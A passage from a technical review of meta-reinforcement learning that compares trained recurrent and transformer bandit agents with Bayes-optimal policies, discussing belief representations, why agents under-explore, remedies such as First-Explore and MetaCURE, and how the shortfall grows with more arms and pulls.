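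Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need, which the theory allows. A coin predictor might, for example, keep heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states, although both contain two heads and one tail. Translating from the network to the counts is then easy, because both states map to the same pair of numbers, but that pair isn't enough to recover which state it came from. A translator trained to minimise squared error therefore outputs a point between the two states, possibly one that the network never reaches in normal play, where training has done nothing to make the network's output sensible.

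Extra detail in memory need not change behaviour. Under a uniform prior, the correct prediction after either sequence is 0.6, and the output layer can produce 0.6 from both states. The asymmetry is therefore not evidence that the agent departs from Bayes-optimal behaviour.

The test may cause part of the asymmetry. When Mikulik and colleagues put a translated memory into the network, they set the first four components and replaced the others with their averages. On the Normal(0,1) bandit, those four components account for 92% of the variation in the trained network's memory. The translator reproduces them with a state error of only 0.018, where 1 is the full variance of a component, yet the output gap is 0.430. The network's output must therefore depend on the discarded 8% or on very small differences in the rest. The discarded part could hold the order of events, as their explanation requires.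 It could equally hold the counts in a curved form that four straight axes can't capture. In that case, the memory would be minimal and still fail the test.

A low state error means that the right belief can be read out of a network's memory, but it is poor evidence that the network learned to track that belief or uses it to act. On three of the four bandits, translating a network's memory into the optimal agent's memory gave errors below 0.07 even when the network was untrained. A large random network tends to give each history its own memory state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from it.

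### The objection that the tasks are too easy

In a review that NeurIPS published with the paper by Mikulik and colleagues, one reviewer calls the number of training runs needed for such simple functions "eye-watering". The backward recursion needs 8,855 evaluations, while each bandit agent trained on five million episodes. The reviewer also thinks that success on a two-armed bandit doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the method could approximate Bayes-optimal agents where no solution is known. Even an agent with perfect beliefs may find it hard to work out the best action. Chess and Go programs look ahead for this reason, an ability these networks lack.

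Another reviewer asked why anyone would expect a departure on problems this simple, and wanted tests on unfamiliar tasks, where the differences in memory might begin to affect behaviour. In the paper's closest test, agents trained on 20-step episodes continued to 30 steps and stayed close to the reference. A further reviewer thought the phrase "virtually indistinguishable" oversold the results. The meta-review of Mikulik and colleagues' paper recommends acceptance, but describes the solvable tasks as seemingly "fundamentally different from problems of real significance".

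The paper concedes much of this. It says that optimal solutions are typically out of reach in more complex tasks, and that further work is needed to find out what kind of suboptimal policy meta-training produces when the conditions for optimality fail.

The objection does limit what the result shows about larger problems. That limit is hard to avoid, because an agent's distance from the optimum can be measured only where the optimum can be computed. A task with a simple solution may also still be hard to learn.

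### Tasks where the agent must seek information

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six classes of task. The first is the two-armed Bernoulli bandit, now with 40 pulls. The reference is again the Gittins index with a discount factor of 0.95, but the weight on rewards after the end of the episode falls to 0.13. The recurrent RL² agent came close to the reference, as in 2020.

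It also did so on three bandits whose arms switch at random during the episode between two win probabilities, for example 0.1 and 0.9, so old evidence loses value. The result was the same on a continuous task in which the agent moves a cart towards a hidden goal at one end of a track or the other, and its only clue is a noisy measure of the distance.

The Tiger task, a standard problem in planning under uncertainty, requires the agent to decide how many times to listen before opening one of two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the treasure door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening indicates the correct side with a probability of 0.8 or 0.7. In the dynamic version, the tiger also changes sides with a probability of 0.1 at every step.

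RL² came close to the optimal return in three of the four versions but fell short in the dynamic version with an accuracy of 0.7. A calculation with Bayes' rule shows that this version leaves little room for error, because opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is at least 91% sure where the tiger is.

| Tiger | Accuracy | Matching sounds in a row to reach 91% | Highest possible certainty |
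|---|---|---|---|
| stays | 0.8 | 2 | approaches 100% |
| stays | 0.7 | 3 | approaches 100% |
| moves | 0.8 | 2 | 96% |
| moves | 0.7 | 5 | 92% |

In the hardest version, the agent has to combine five noisy sounds, discount the older ones correctly, and recognise when its certainty is between 91% and 92%. A slightly inaccurate belief can lead to a bad decision here, but it matters little in the other versions.

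The second failure occurred on a task that Kuo and colleagues call the oracle bandit. Each episode lasts six pulls. One of ten ordinary arms is the target and gives a reward of 5 per pull, while the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the target. On the first pull, an ordinary arm gives 1.4 on average and the oracle only 0.55, but the oracle identifies the target, which the agent can then pull five times for a reward of 5 each time. This strategy averages 25.55 per episode, while searching the ordinary arms without the oracle averages 14.4.

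The RL² agent learned to pull the oracle first but then didn't use the answer consistently. Unlike agents that never give up reward for information, it had learned that doing so was worthwhile. Pulling the oracle is worthwhile even for an agent that reads the answer imprecisely. An agent that could only narrow the target down to three arms, and then tried them in turn, would still earn 21.55. An agent trained on average reward can therefore learn to pull the oracle well before it can use the answer properly.

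Both failures are departures from Bayes-optimality, because the test tasks came from the training distribution. On the oracle bandit, the optimal policy can also be worked out by simple reasoning, without an approximate index.

### Training the memory to predict

In an ordinary RL² agent, reward is the only signal that shapes the memory. Kuo and colleagues compared it with an agent whose memory learns by prediction. Its recurrent layer feeds a narrow layer, the bottleneck, which describes a probability distribution over a hidden variable m. From m and the chosen action, two additional networks predict the next observation o and the next reward r. Training the memory means maximising, summed over the steps of an episode,

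log p(oₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) + log p(rₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) − KL( qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁ )

Here qₜ is the distribution in the bottleneck at step t. The first two terms are larger when the predictions are better. The last term, which has a small weight, penalizes how far the distribution moves in one step, so the memory should change only when a new observation improves its predictions. A separate policy network receives the bottleneck's contents and learns from reward, but its training doesn't alter the memory.

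This agent approached the optimal return on the hardest Tiger version and learned the optimal policy on the oracle bandit. The RL² agent had the same recurrent layer, a bottleneck of the same size and the same kind of policy layers, and the prediction networks play no part in choosing actions. The RL² architecture could therefore represent the optimal policy, but training by reward alone didn't find it.

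The oracle bandit suggests a reason. Storing the oracle's answer more precisely earns no extra reward until the policy makes some use of it, and the policy can't make full use of it until the memory clearly separates the ten possible answers. Learning to predict the next reward avoids this deadlock. That reward depends on whether the chosen arm is the target, so even a random pull after the oracle's answer provides a signal for training the memory to store the answer correctly.

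Kuo and colleagues also repeated the simulation test, using histories generated by the optimal agent instead of the trained network. This answers a 2020 reviewer's question about the effect of using the trained network's histories. On the ordinary two-armed bandit, where both agents earned near-optimal rewards, the state error for translating the optimal agent's memory into the bottleneck was 0.054 for RL² and 0.008 for the predictive agent. On the oracle bandit, it was 0.51 for RL² and 0.02 for the predictive agent.

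The improvement appears only in the bottleneck. In the recurrent layer, the predictive agent's error on the two-armed bandit was 0.21, higher than the 0.11 of RL². So the predictive agent's recurrent layer still holds a redundant record of the past, and the agent forms a compact belief only in the bottleneck, which feeds the policy. RL² acted almost optimally on most tasks without such a compact belief, so good behaviour doesn't require a minimal memory.

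Optimal histories also have a drawback on the oracle bandit. The optimal agent pulls the target arm from the second pull onward, and the network's input includes the last action, so after that pull the input itself identifies the target. The belief about the target could be read from the recurrent layer of RL² with an error of only 0.005, but this is little evidence that RL² remembers the target and merely fails to act on it when it chooses its own actions.

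Two ablations, experiments that alter one part of the method at a time, help to explain where the improvement comes from. In one, Kuo and colleagues let reward train the memory alongside prediction. This brought no consistent benefit, so the memory can learn what the policy needs without any signal from reward. In the other, they removed the penalty on changes in the bottleneck. The output gap on the oracle bandit, when translating from the optimal agent to the network, shows how much this matters:

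| Training signal for the memory | Output gap (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Prediction and penalty | 0.03 ± 0.04 |
| Prediction, penalty and reward | 0.09 ± 0.05 |
| Reward only (RL²) | 0.12 ± 0.10 |
| Prediction without penalty | 0.59 ± 0.08 |

Prediction without the penalty did far worse on this measure than reward alone. The same was true on the hardest version of Tiger, where translating the network's memory into the optimal agent's gave an output gap of 0.28 without the penalty, compared with 0.03 for RL² and 0.02 for the full method. The paper's main text summarises the ablations using the easier dynamic Tiger, where removing the penalty makes little difference. On some other tasks, including the changing bandits, parts of the match with the optimal agent improved without it.

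Kuo and colleagues attribute the better memory largely to predictive learning. Their results partly support this, since the memory could be trained without reward. But on the two tasks where RL² fails, the match with the optimal beliefs also depended on the penalty. They didn't test an agent with the penalty and reward but no prediction, so the experiments don't show how much the penalty would achieve by itself. These measurements also compare memories, which can match poorly even when an agent earns near-optimal rewards.

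The oracle bandit shows that ordinary training of RL² can stop short of the optimal policy, even on a task with six pulls and a solution that fits in one sentence. This doesn't prove that reward can never train an adequate memory. Kuo and colleagues trained at least five networks of each kind with one reinforcement learning algorithm, and a longer run or a different algorithm might find the optimal policy. They also found an advantage for predictive agents in two transfer tests, but all their tasks are small enough to solve, and apart from the oracle bandit, none of their bandits has more than two arms.

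## Why do trained agents explore too little?

Some recurrent agents explore far less than the Bayes-optimal agent would. The best-documented cause is that early in training they can't yet use what they discover, so exploring lowers their reward and they learn to avoid it. Giving up on the best arm isn't enough to show that an agent explores too little, because the Bayes-optimal agent also does this in some tasks. When tasks are short, it may be optimal not to explore at all.

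### Optimal agents also abandon good arms

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.75 on every pull. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Gittins index of B starts at 0.87, so the optimal agent tries B first. If that pull fails, the index drops to 0.70 and the agent switches to A. It never returns to B, because pulling A provides no information about B and so B's index stays at 0.70.

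After one failure, there is still a 1 in 16 chance that B's true payoff rate is above 0.75. Half of all tasks start with a failure, so in about 3% of tasks the optimal agent pulls the better arm once and never tries it again. Averaged over all tasks, going back to check would lose more reward than it would gain.

Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild proved in 1974 that it can happen to an optimal agent in a two-armed bandit with win-or-lose rewards, and *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended the result to discounted bandits more generally. Jacko points out that the result depends on discounting, since Kelly showed in 1981 that the index rule for the undiscounted problem leads to complete learning. Discounting limits how much a discovery can be worth, so at some point another test gives up more reward than it can gain.

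Recurrent agents train on tasks of limited length, which limits how much they can gain from a discovery. The rate at which an agent abandons the best arm therefore shows a departure from Bayes-optimality only when compared with the optimal agent's rate on the same tasks.

### When it is right not to learn at all

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied a two-armed bandit in which the best policy can be to ignore one arm. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other has an average reward μ, drawn for each task from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Each pull of this arm also adds noise with standard deviation σ_l. The agent has T pulls, which they call its lifetime.

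They consider agents that first pull the uncertain arm n times and then stay with whichever arm looks better. If m is the posterior mean of the uncertain arm after those n pulls, the expected return is

−n + (T − n) · E[ max(m, 0) ]

The trial pulls cost 1 each on average. On each remaining pull the agent expects to earn m if m is positive, and otherwise takes the safe 0. With σ_p and σ_l both equal to 1, the formula gives these returns:

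| Lifetime | No trial pulls | 1 trial pull | 2 trial pulls | 3 trial pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.77 | −1.65 | −2.63 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.49 | 2.27 | 2.17 |

With ten pulls, the agent should never pull the uncertain arm, although it is the better arm in 16% of tasks. Even if one pull revealed μ exactly, using that knowledge in the other nine would gain only 0.75 on average, less than the expected loss of 1 from the pull itself. With 100 pulls on the same bandit, the agent should make two trial pulls.

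Not learning can be optimal when tasks vary so little that the uncertain arm is hardly ever better, or when rewards are so noisy that the agent can't learn enough in its lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between the conditions where exploring is optimal and those where it isn't. With longer lifetimes, exploring was optimal under more conditions.

They then trained recurrent RL² agents with 48 LSTM units on many combinations of σ_p and σ_l. To measure exploration, they tested the agents on bandits whose uncertain arm was always the worse one and counted how often the agents pulled it. The agents fell into the two groups the calculation predicts, and the boundary between the groups moved with the lifetime as predicted. Many agents that never explore have therefore learned the right policy for their training tasks.

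The agreement broke down near the boundary. For one setting with a lifetime of 100, where the calculation slightly favours exploring, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights. Some of the networks explored, while others never pulled the uncertain arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

The networks that never explored did depart from Bayes-optimal behaviour. If anything, the formula understates the value of exploring, because it fixes the number of trial pulls in advance. An agent that can stop after a terrible first result, or continue after an encouraging one, earns more by exploring, so the exact Bayes-optimal agent also explores in some tasks just beyond the calculated boundary. The networks may lose little reward by departing from optimal behaviour, since never exploring earns almost as much there as the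 best fixed number of trial pulls.

The training schedule may have contributed. Lange and Sprekeler raised the discount factor from 0.4 to 0.999 during training. At 0.4, a reward three pulls ahead counts for only 6% of its value, so early training favoured the safe arm unless the uncertain arm's payoffs varied enormously. A bonus for random choice, which started high and faded, worked against this, and they found it important for training.

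Lifetime had a similar effect in a 6×6 grid world with a small reward at a fixed location and medium and large rewards at uncertain locations. Agents with short lifetimes always walked to the small reward. With longer lifetimes, they searched first for the medium reward and eventually for the large one. This trend is sensible, but Lange and Sprekeler didn't compute the optimal policy for this task, so we can't tell whether the agents explored optimally.

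### How training can teach an agent not to explore

In the 1,000-network experiment, exploring was about as good as staying safe. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023; revised 2024) describes how training can also fail when exploring would be far better. This failure requires that exploring lowers immediate reward and is worthwhile only if the agent then uses the result reliably.

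Suppose a task has ten pulls and a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.5. An unknown arm always gives 2 in one third of tasks and always −1 in the rest, so one pull reveals which kind it is. The first pull of the unknown arm gives 0 on average, 0.5 less than the safe arm.

On each of the nine later pulls, the agent chooses the better arm with probability q. If the unknown arm is good, choosing it gains 1.5 over the safe arm. If it is bad, choosing it loses 1.5. Averaged over both cases, each later pull gains (1/3)·1.5q − (2/3)·1.5(1−q), or 1.5q − 1. Trying the unknown arm first therefore changes the total return, compared with always staying safe, by

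−0.5 + 9 · (1.5q − 1)

| Probability of acting correctly on the result (q) | Gain from trying the unknown arm first |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2.75 |
| 0.60 | −1.40 |
| 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 0.80 | +1.30 |
| 1.00 | +4.00 |

An optimal agent gains 4 by exploring. But an untrained network picks arms more or less at random whatever it has found, so its q is 0.5 and it loses 2.75 by exploring. Training is based on the returns the current agent gets, so it makes the agent less likely to pick the unknown arm.

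This also removes the experience the agent needs to improve q. Raising q by 0.1 adds 1.35 to the return of an episode in which the agent has tried the unknown arm, and nothing to any other episode. The average return therefore rises by 0.675 if the agent tries the arm in half of all episodes, but by only 0.0135 if it tries the arm in 1% of them, which leaves almost no signal for learning exploitation. Always choosing the safe arm is then a local optimum, where small changes to the policy make it worse even though a much better policy exists.

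The break-even point near q = 0.70 assumes that the agent is equally reliable after good and bad results. A cautious agent that already returns to the safe arm after every bad result needs much less skill before exploring raises its expected reward. It only has to choose the unknown arm on more than one in nine of the pulls that follow a good result. But it still has to respond differently to good and bad results, and it can only learn to do so from episodes in which it explores.

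### Experiments on the trap

Norman and Clune tested RL² on three kinds of task, including bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the other nine has a mean reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and noise is added on every pull. In a control version, the first arm gives 0, so trying the other arms doesn't reduce reward on average.

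They compared RL² with their own method, First-Explore, which trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. On the two navigation tasks, they also tested VariBAD, which trains a separate model to infer the task, and HyperX, which adds a temporary reward for visiting novel states. The scores are average total rewards over five training runs:

| Task | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | First-Explore |
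|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | 56.1 | – | – | 127.7 |
| Bandit, first arm pays 0 | 117.9 | – | – | 128.4 |
| Treasure rooms, exploring costs reward | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Treasure rooms, exploring costs nothing | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Ray maze | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

On the bandit with the 0.5 arm, four of the five RL² runs pulled only that arm and scored exactly 50. The average implies that the fifth scored about 80. Thompson sampling, which needs no training, scored 123.3.

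The Bayes-optimal agent for this bandit must earn, on average, at least as much as First-Explore (about 128) and no more than an agent that knew the best arm from the start (about 149). Norman and Clune didn't compute its exact score, but these bounds put RL² between 72 and 93 points short of it. Since the test tasks came from the training distribution, a wrong prior can't explain the gap.

The control version, in which the first arm pays 0 instead of 0.5, points to the cause. Raising that payoff to 0.5 can't hurt an optimal agent, which could treat each 0.5 as a 0 and earn at least as much as before. But the change cut RL²'s score by more than half. A recurrent network can evidently represent a good policy for this bandit, since one that scores 117.9 on the control version would score at least that much here if it treated each 0.5 as a 0.

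The comparison between RL² and First-Explore is less controlled, because the two methods differ in architecture and training algorithm as well as in how they separate exploration from exploitation. Norman and Clune ran RL² with VariBAD's official code and describe it as a recurrent network, but don't name the type of recurrent layer. First-Explore uses a transformer, which has access to the whole history instead of compressing it into a recurrent state, and it learns by imitating its own more successful episodes. First-Explore was ahead by 10.5 points even on the control bandit, where the trap doesn't apply, and Norman and Clune don't explain that lead.

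They also claim that the failure persists however long training lasts. Their evidence comes from the treasure rooms, where RL² and VariBAD settled into standing still almost immediately. On the bandit, RL² was still improving after ten hours, so they extended those runs to 40 hours, twice as long as First-Explore's. Even that much training doesn't prove that the remaining runs would never escape this failure.

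The treasure rooms are 9×9 grids in which the agent sees only its own coordinates. Each room contains eight objects with values between −4 and 2, and the agent has ten episodes of nine steps in the same room. A new object has an average value of −1. One third of the objects have a positive value, which averages 1, so trying new objects raises the expected total reward only if the agent returns to the good ones in more than three later episodes. RL² and VariBAD rarely moved. When Norman and Clune changed the range of values to 0 to 2, all the methods moved and earned a reasonable reward.

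Agents can fall into this trap even when exploring loses less reward. In an intermediate version of the task, trying a new object loses about 0.4 reward on average, and it takes just over one return visit to make up the loss. RL² earned 0.4 there, up from 0.2 in the hardest version but far less than First-Explore's 4.4.

In the ray maze, the agent navigates with 15 distance readings and can see three goals but not their rewards. Each goal gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, and the agent can collect only one per episode. Over four episodes, an agent that tries one goal and returns to it only if it was good has an expected total reward of −0.4 + 3·0.3 = 0.5. If the first goal was bad, trying another in the second episode adds an expected 0.2, which raises the total to 0.5 + 0.7·0.2 = 0.64. This is an upper limit on the Bayes-optimal score, because the agent may not always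 find a goal in time. In all five runs, RL² learned to spin on the spot and scored exactly 0.

### The trap is not inevitable

The bandit that Lange and Sprekeler used also meets both conditions for the trap. A trial pull reduces reward by 1 on average, and an agent that ignored the result would lose by exploring. Yet their recurrent agents learned to explore when the benefit was large enough, and some stopped exploring completely only near the boundary, so the two conditions can lead to failure but don't guarantee it. Learning to exploit a result is easier with two arms than with the ten in Norman and Clune's bandit, and Lange and Sprekeler's agents began training with a strong bonus for random choice. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which one matters.

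RL² also learned to give up immediate reward on the oracle bandit of Kuo and colleagues, where using the oracle's answer even roughly raises the return. So having to give up immediate reward doesn't by itself stop RL² from learning to explore. Whether it learns to depends on how skilled the agent must be before exploring raises its return, and how much of that skill it can acquire before training suppresses exploration.

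### When a greedy objective is enough

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, report that agents can learn to explore without any explicit incentive. They use "greedy" mostly to mean that the objective contains no exploration bonus, and their main agent maximises discounted future reward, as RL² does. Their result therefore conflicts less with Norman and Clune's than it appears to.

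One study trained Llama 3.2, a pretrained transformer language model with three billion parameters, on three-armed bandits. Each bandit lasted an average of 30 pulls before a new one replaced it. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the agent scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling scored 0.61. The agent's score was close to 0 when each bandit lasted only one pull on average, or when its memory was very short.

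The experiment removes most of what creates the trap:

- All training data came from random actions, so the agent couldn't stop exploring during training and always saw what happens after a discovery.
- The training algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the value of an action on the assumption that the best-looking action follows at every later step. In the ten-pull example, this would credit exploration with something closer to the gain at q = 1 than the loss at q = 0.5.
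- No arm had a known payoff, so there was no safe choice to fall back on.
- Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts filled the agent's memory with the results of random actions. It could therefore profit from information that it hadn't chosen to collect.

They also trained an agent that ignored all reward beyond the current episode, which in the bandit is a single pull, and it performed about as well. They suggest that the transformer's outputs vary with its history in a way that resembles Thompson sampling. As support, they show that its choices vary at first and become consistent as evidence accumulates.

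Across repeated trials on the same bandit, the agent's choices varied at first and later converged, but this can't distinguish exploration from greedy choice. Each trial started from different random experience, so an agent that always picked the arm with the highest estimated payoff would also choose different arms at first and converge as its estimates became accurate. In grid worlds, where finding the goal takes a sequence of moves, the agent did benefit from looking ahead. Its score rose from 0.41 to 0.67 when training counted rewards from later episodes.

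These results suggest that an agent can learn to explore under the usual objective, given suitable training data. They don't show that a recurrent agent can do so when it has to collect that data itself.

### When greedier agents earn more

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Greedy Wins* that training made language-model agents greedier, though most earned average rewards close to those of standard bandit algorithms. They trained Qwen 2.5 models, which are also transformers, on five-armed bandits with 50 pulls and tested them with 300 pulls. Some agents learned from the bandit's reward, and others learned to imitate the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total.

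To detect agents that stopped exploring too soon, they counted the episodes in which an agent never chose the best arm again after a certain pull. The results for the larger model, over 64 test episodes, were:

| Agent | Average reward over 300 pulls | Episodes without the best arm after pull 50 | After pull 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on the bandit's reward | 1.01 | 1 | 3 |
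| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 5 | 6 |
| Shown worked UCB examples | 1.05 | 4 | 4 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 2 | 3 |
| Always the highest average so far | 1.01 | 16 | 16 |

The agent trained on the bandit's reward abandoned the best arm no more often than UCB did. The two agents rewarded for matching UCB abandoned it more often than UCB, but only in one to three more episodes out of 64. This count is a poor measure of exploration quality. The untrained model never abandoned the best arm but earned the least, while the two agents rewarded for matching UCB earned slightly more than UCB despite abandoning the best arm more often.

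Chen and colleagues traced the imitators' behaviour partly to a changed formula. In UCB, an arm's bonus grows slowly while the agent pulls other arms, so the agent eventually tries that arm again. With their settings, an arm pulled twice has a bonus of 0.70 at pull 50 and 0.84 at pull 300. The agents rewarded for matching UCB usually wrote down a variant in which the bonus depends only on the arm's own number of pulls. Under that variant, the same arm's bonus would stay at 0.37 however long the agent neglected it.

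Permanently dropping an arm isn't in itself a departure from Bayes-optimal behaviour. The Gittins index of an arm also stays constant while the agent pulls others, and an agent that follows it can abandon the best arm for good. The variant isn't a Gittins index, though, and its bonus may well be the wrong size. Chen and colleagues treat permanently dropping an arm as a flaw, and it may be one for an agent that must run indefinitely. But they didn't compare their agents with a Bayes-optimal one, so the results don't show whether the agents explored too little for their tasks.

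The training trap is also an unlikely cause of this greedy behaviour. The prompt listed each arm's average reward and number of pulls, so the models didn't have to learn to remember results, and a language model can compare five averages before it is trained on bandits. The bandits also had no safe arm. Chen and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the training data, in which informative exploratory choices are rare and greedy ones are common. They add that UCB itself picks the arm with the highest average on most later pulls, so an agent trained to imitate it can collect most of its reward by doing the same.

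### Remedies and the objectives they change

Some remedies for under-exploration change only how training reaches its goal, while others change the goal itself. If the goal changes, the agent may explore more without getting closer to the Bayes-optimal policy, because it is learning to solve a different problem.

VariBAD keeps the same training objective but trains one part of the network to infer the task and another to choose actions for reward, much like the predictive agent of Kuo and colleagues. This can help an agent that explores but remembers the results badly. It made no difference in Norman and Clune's deceptive tasks, because the policy still learns from its own returns, and exploring lowers those returns as long as the policy is bad at exploiting what it finds.

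HyperX temporarily adds a bonus for novel states to the training objective. The bonus shrinks to zero by the end of training, so the final objective is again the expected return. In the treasure rooms, the bonus made the agent move, but mostly to places it had already visited, and the agent didn't learn to return to the good objects. It stopped moving as the bonus faded. Norman and Clune saw the same outcome with training runs ten times longer and ten times shorter. They note that HyperX was designed for tasks where rewards are hard to find, which is a different problem from rewards that discourage exploration.

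A permanent bonus would keep the agent exploring, but it would also change which policy is optimal. In Lange and Sprekeler's bandit with ten pulls, the optimal policy is never to pull the uncertain arm. A bonus of more than 1 for trying it once would outweigh the expected loss of reward, so even a perfectly trained agent would pull it.

*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate exploration policy and rewards it for gaining information about the task. Two models predict the next observation and reward, one using the identity of the current task and the other using only the agent's experience so far. The exploration reward is the difference between their errors, so the policy seeks out situations where knowing the task would improve the prediction. Pure noise gives no reward, because neither model can predict it. In a region of random noise in one test environment, the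 model given the task identity had an average error of 1.312, but the average exploration reward was −0.006.

But information about the task isn't always useful. Learning whether an arm's reward is −1 or −3 gives as much information as learning whether it is −1 or 2, if the probabilities are the same. Only the second could change what a sensible agent does. Norman and Clune similarly object that a policy rewarded for information may spend its time measuring exactly how bad the bad actions are. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a share of the ordinary reward to the exploration reward improved results, and this should also reduce the problem.

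MetaCURE also aims for the highest return in the last episode, after a phase in which exploring carries no penalty. That goal is reasonable for a robot that can practise before it is put to work, but it differs from the cumulative return that defines the Bayes-optimal agent here. Suppose the safe arm in the ten-pull example gives 1.9 instead of 0.5. Trying the unknown arm then lowers expected reward by 1.9 on the first pull and raises it by only 0.3 in total over the other nine, even with perfect exploitation. An agent judged by its total return should therefore keep pulling the safe arm, while one judged only by its last pull should explore, because it has a one in three chance of ending on an arm that gives 2.

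First-Explore falls between these approaches. It rewards the exploration policy only for episodes that help the exploitation policy get more reward afterwards. Neither policy learns from cumulative return, so the method avoids the trap of exploring too little. After training, Norman and Clune test different numbers of exploration episodes before the switch to exploitation and keep the number with the highest cumulative return. This lets them keep exploration to a minimum when it doesn't increase that return.

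The cumulative return therefore determines when the agent switches from exploring to exploiting, but not how it explores. The exploration policy doesn't account for the reward lost by what it tries, and the switch comes after the same number of episodes in every task. In the ray maze, the optimal agent tries a second goal only if the first was bad. A fixed schedule earns at most 0.5 if it visits one new goal and then exploits, and at most 0.22 if it visits two new goals in every maze. First-Explore scored 0.47, so most of its shortfall from the limit of 0.64 could come from the fixed schedule rather than from poor navigation.

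Norman and Clune don't continue training the combined policy on cumulative return. Doing so would restore the original objective, but the agent would start out already exploiting well, and exploring would increase its return. In the ten-pull example, an agent with a q of 0.9 gains 2.65 by trying the unknown arm, so further training would reinforce exploration instead of suppressing it. If a recurrent agent trained from this starting point kept exploring and approached the optimal score, that would be good evidence that the trap comes from early training and not from the objective itself.

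## How does the shortfall grow with more options and longer episodes?

In bandits with few arms or few pulls, recurrent agents earn about as much reward as the index policy. In the largest bandit in the early experiments, with 50 arms and 1,000 pulls, a recurrent agent achieved only 78% of the index policy's gain over random choice. The shortfall grows partly because the network has to handle many more situations, and partly because long episodes make it harder to identify, through reinforcement learning, which early choices led to higher reward.

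### Counting the situations

With K win-or-lose arms, the sufficient statistics are 2K counts, and every pull adds 1 to one of them. The number of possible count vectors after t pulls is therefore the number of ways to divide t pulls among 2K counts:

C(t + 2K − 1, 2K − 1)

After 20 pulls of a two-armed bandit, there are C(23, 3) = 1,771 possible vectors of win and loss counts for the arms. With ten arms and 100 pulls, there are C(119, 19), or about 5 × 10²¹. Mikulik and colleagues trained on five million episodes for their two-armed bandits. That many episodes would end at each of the 1,771 vectors about 2,800 times on average, but with ten arms and 100 pulls they would reach at most one in every 10¹⁵ vectors. Nearly every long history in a new task would therefore be one that did not occur in training, and the network would have to generalise from others.

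The raw number of count vectors overstates the difficulty, because many of them differ only in how the arms are numbered. If all arms have the same prior, an agent that has learned what to do after two wins on arm 3 and a loss on arm 7 could apply the same rule to any other pair of arms.

| Arms | Pulls | Possible count vectors | Ignoring the arms' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1,771 | 891 |
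| 50 | 10 | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 2,139 |
| 5 | 100 | 4.3 × 10¹² | over 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 100 | 4.9 × 10²¹ | over 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 50 | 500 | about 2 × 10¹¹⁵ | over 10⁵⁰ |

With only ten pulls, extra arms add almost nothing once the labels drop out. Long episodes with many arms remain enormous either way.

A compact solution still exists. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the Gittins index can be read from a table with one entry for each combination of pulls and wins, with the agent looking up each arm separately. A table of 5,151 entries covers up to 100 pulls of any arm, however many arms there are. But an ordinary network isn't built to treat arms as interchangeable or to score them one at a time, so it has to learn some equivalent of this from rewards.

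### The bandit scores of 2016 and 2017

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits with 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls, training a separate agent for each combination. They drew the arms' win probabilities from the uniform distribution. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) repeated these tests with an agent called SNAIL and added a bandit with 50 arms and 1,000 pulls. SNAIL combines convolutions over time with attention, so it can access individual past steps instead of relying on a recurrent state. It is closer to a transformer than to a recurrent network and serves here as a comparison.

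The scores are average total rewards. The last column divides the recurrent agent's gain over random choice by the index policy's gain.

| Pulls | Arms | Gittins index | Thompson | UCB1 | Recurrent agent | SNAIL | Recurrent share of index gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 106% |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 106% |
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 121% |
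| 100 | 5 | 78.3 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 101% |
| 100 | 10 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 102% |
| 100 | 50 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 99% |
| 500 | 5 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 | 408.1 | 97% |
| 500 | 10 | 437.8 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 432.5 | 432.4 | 97% |
| 500 | 50 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 438.9 | 442.6 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 944.1 | – | – | 847.4 | 889.8 | 78% |

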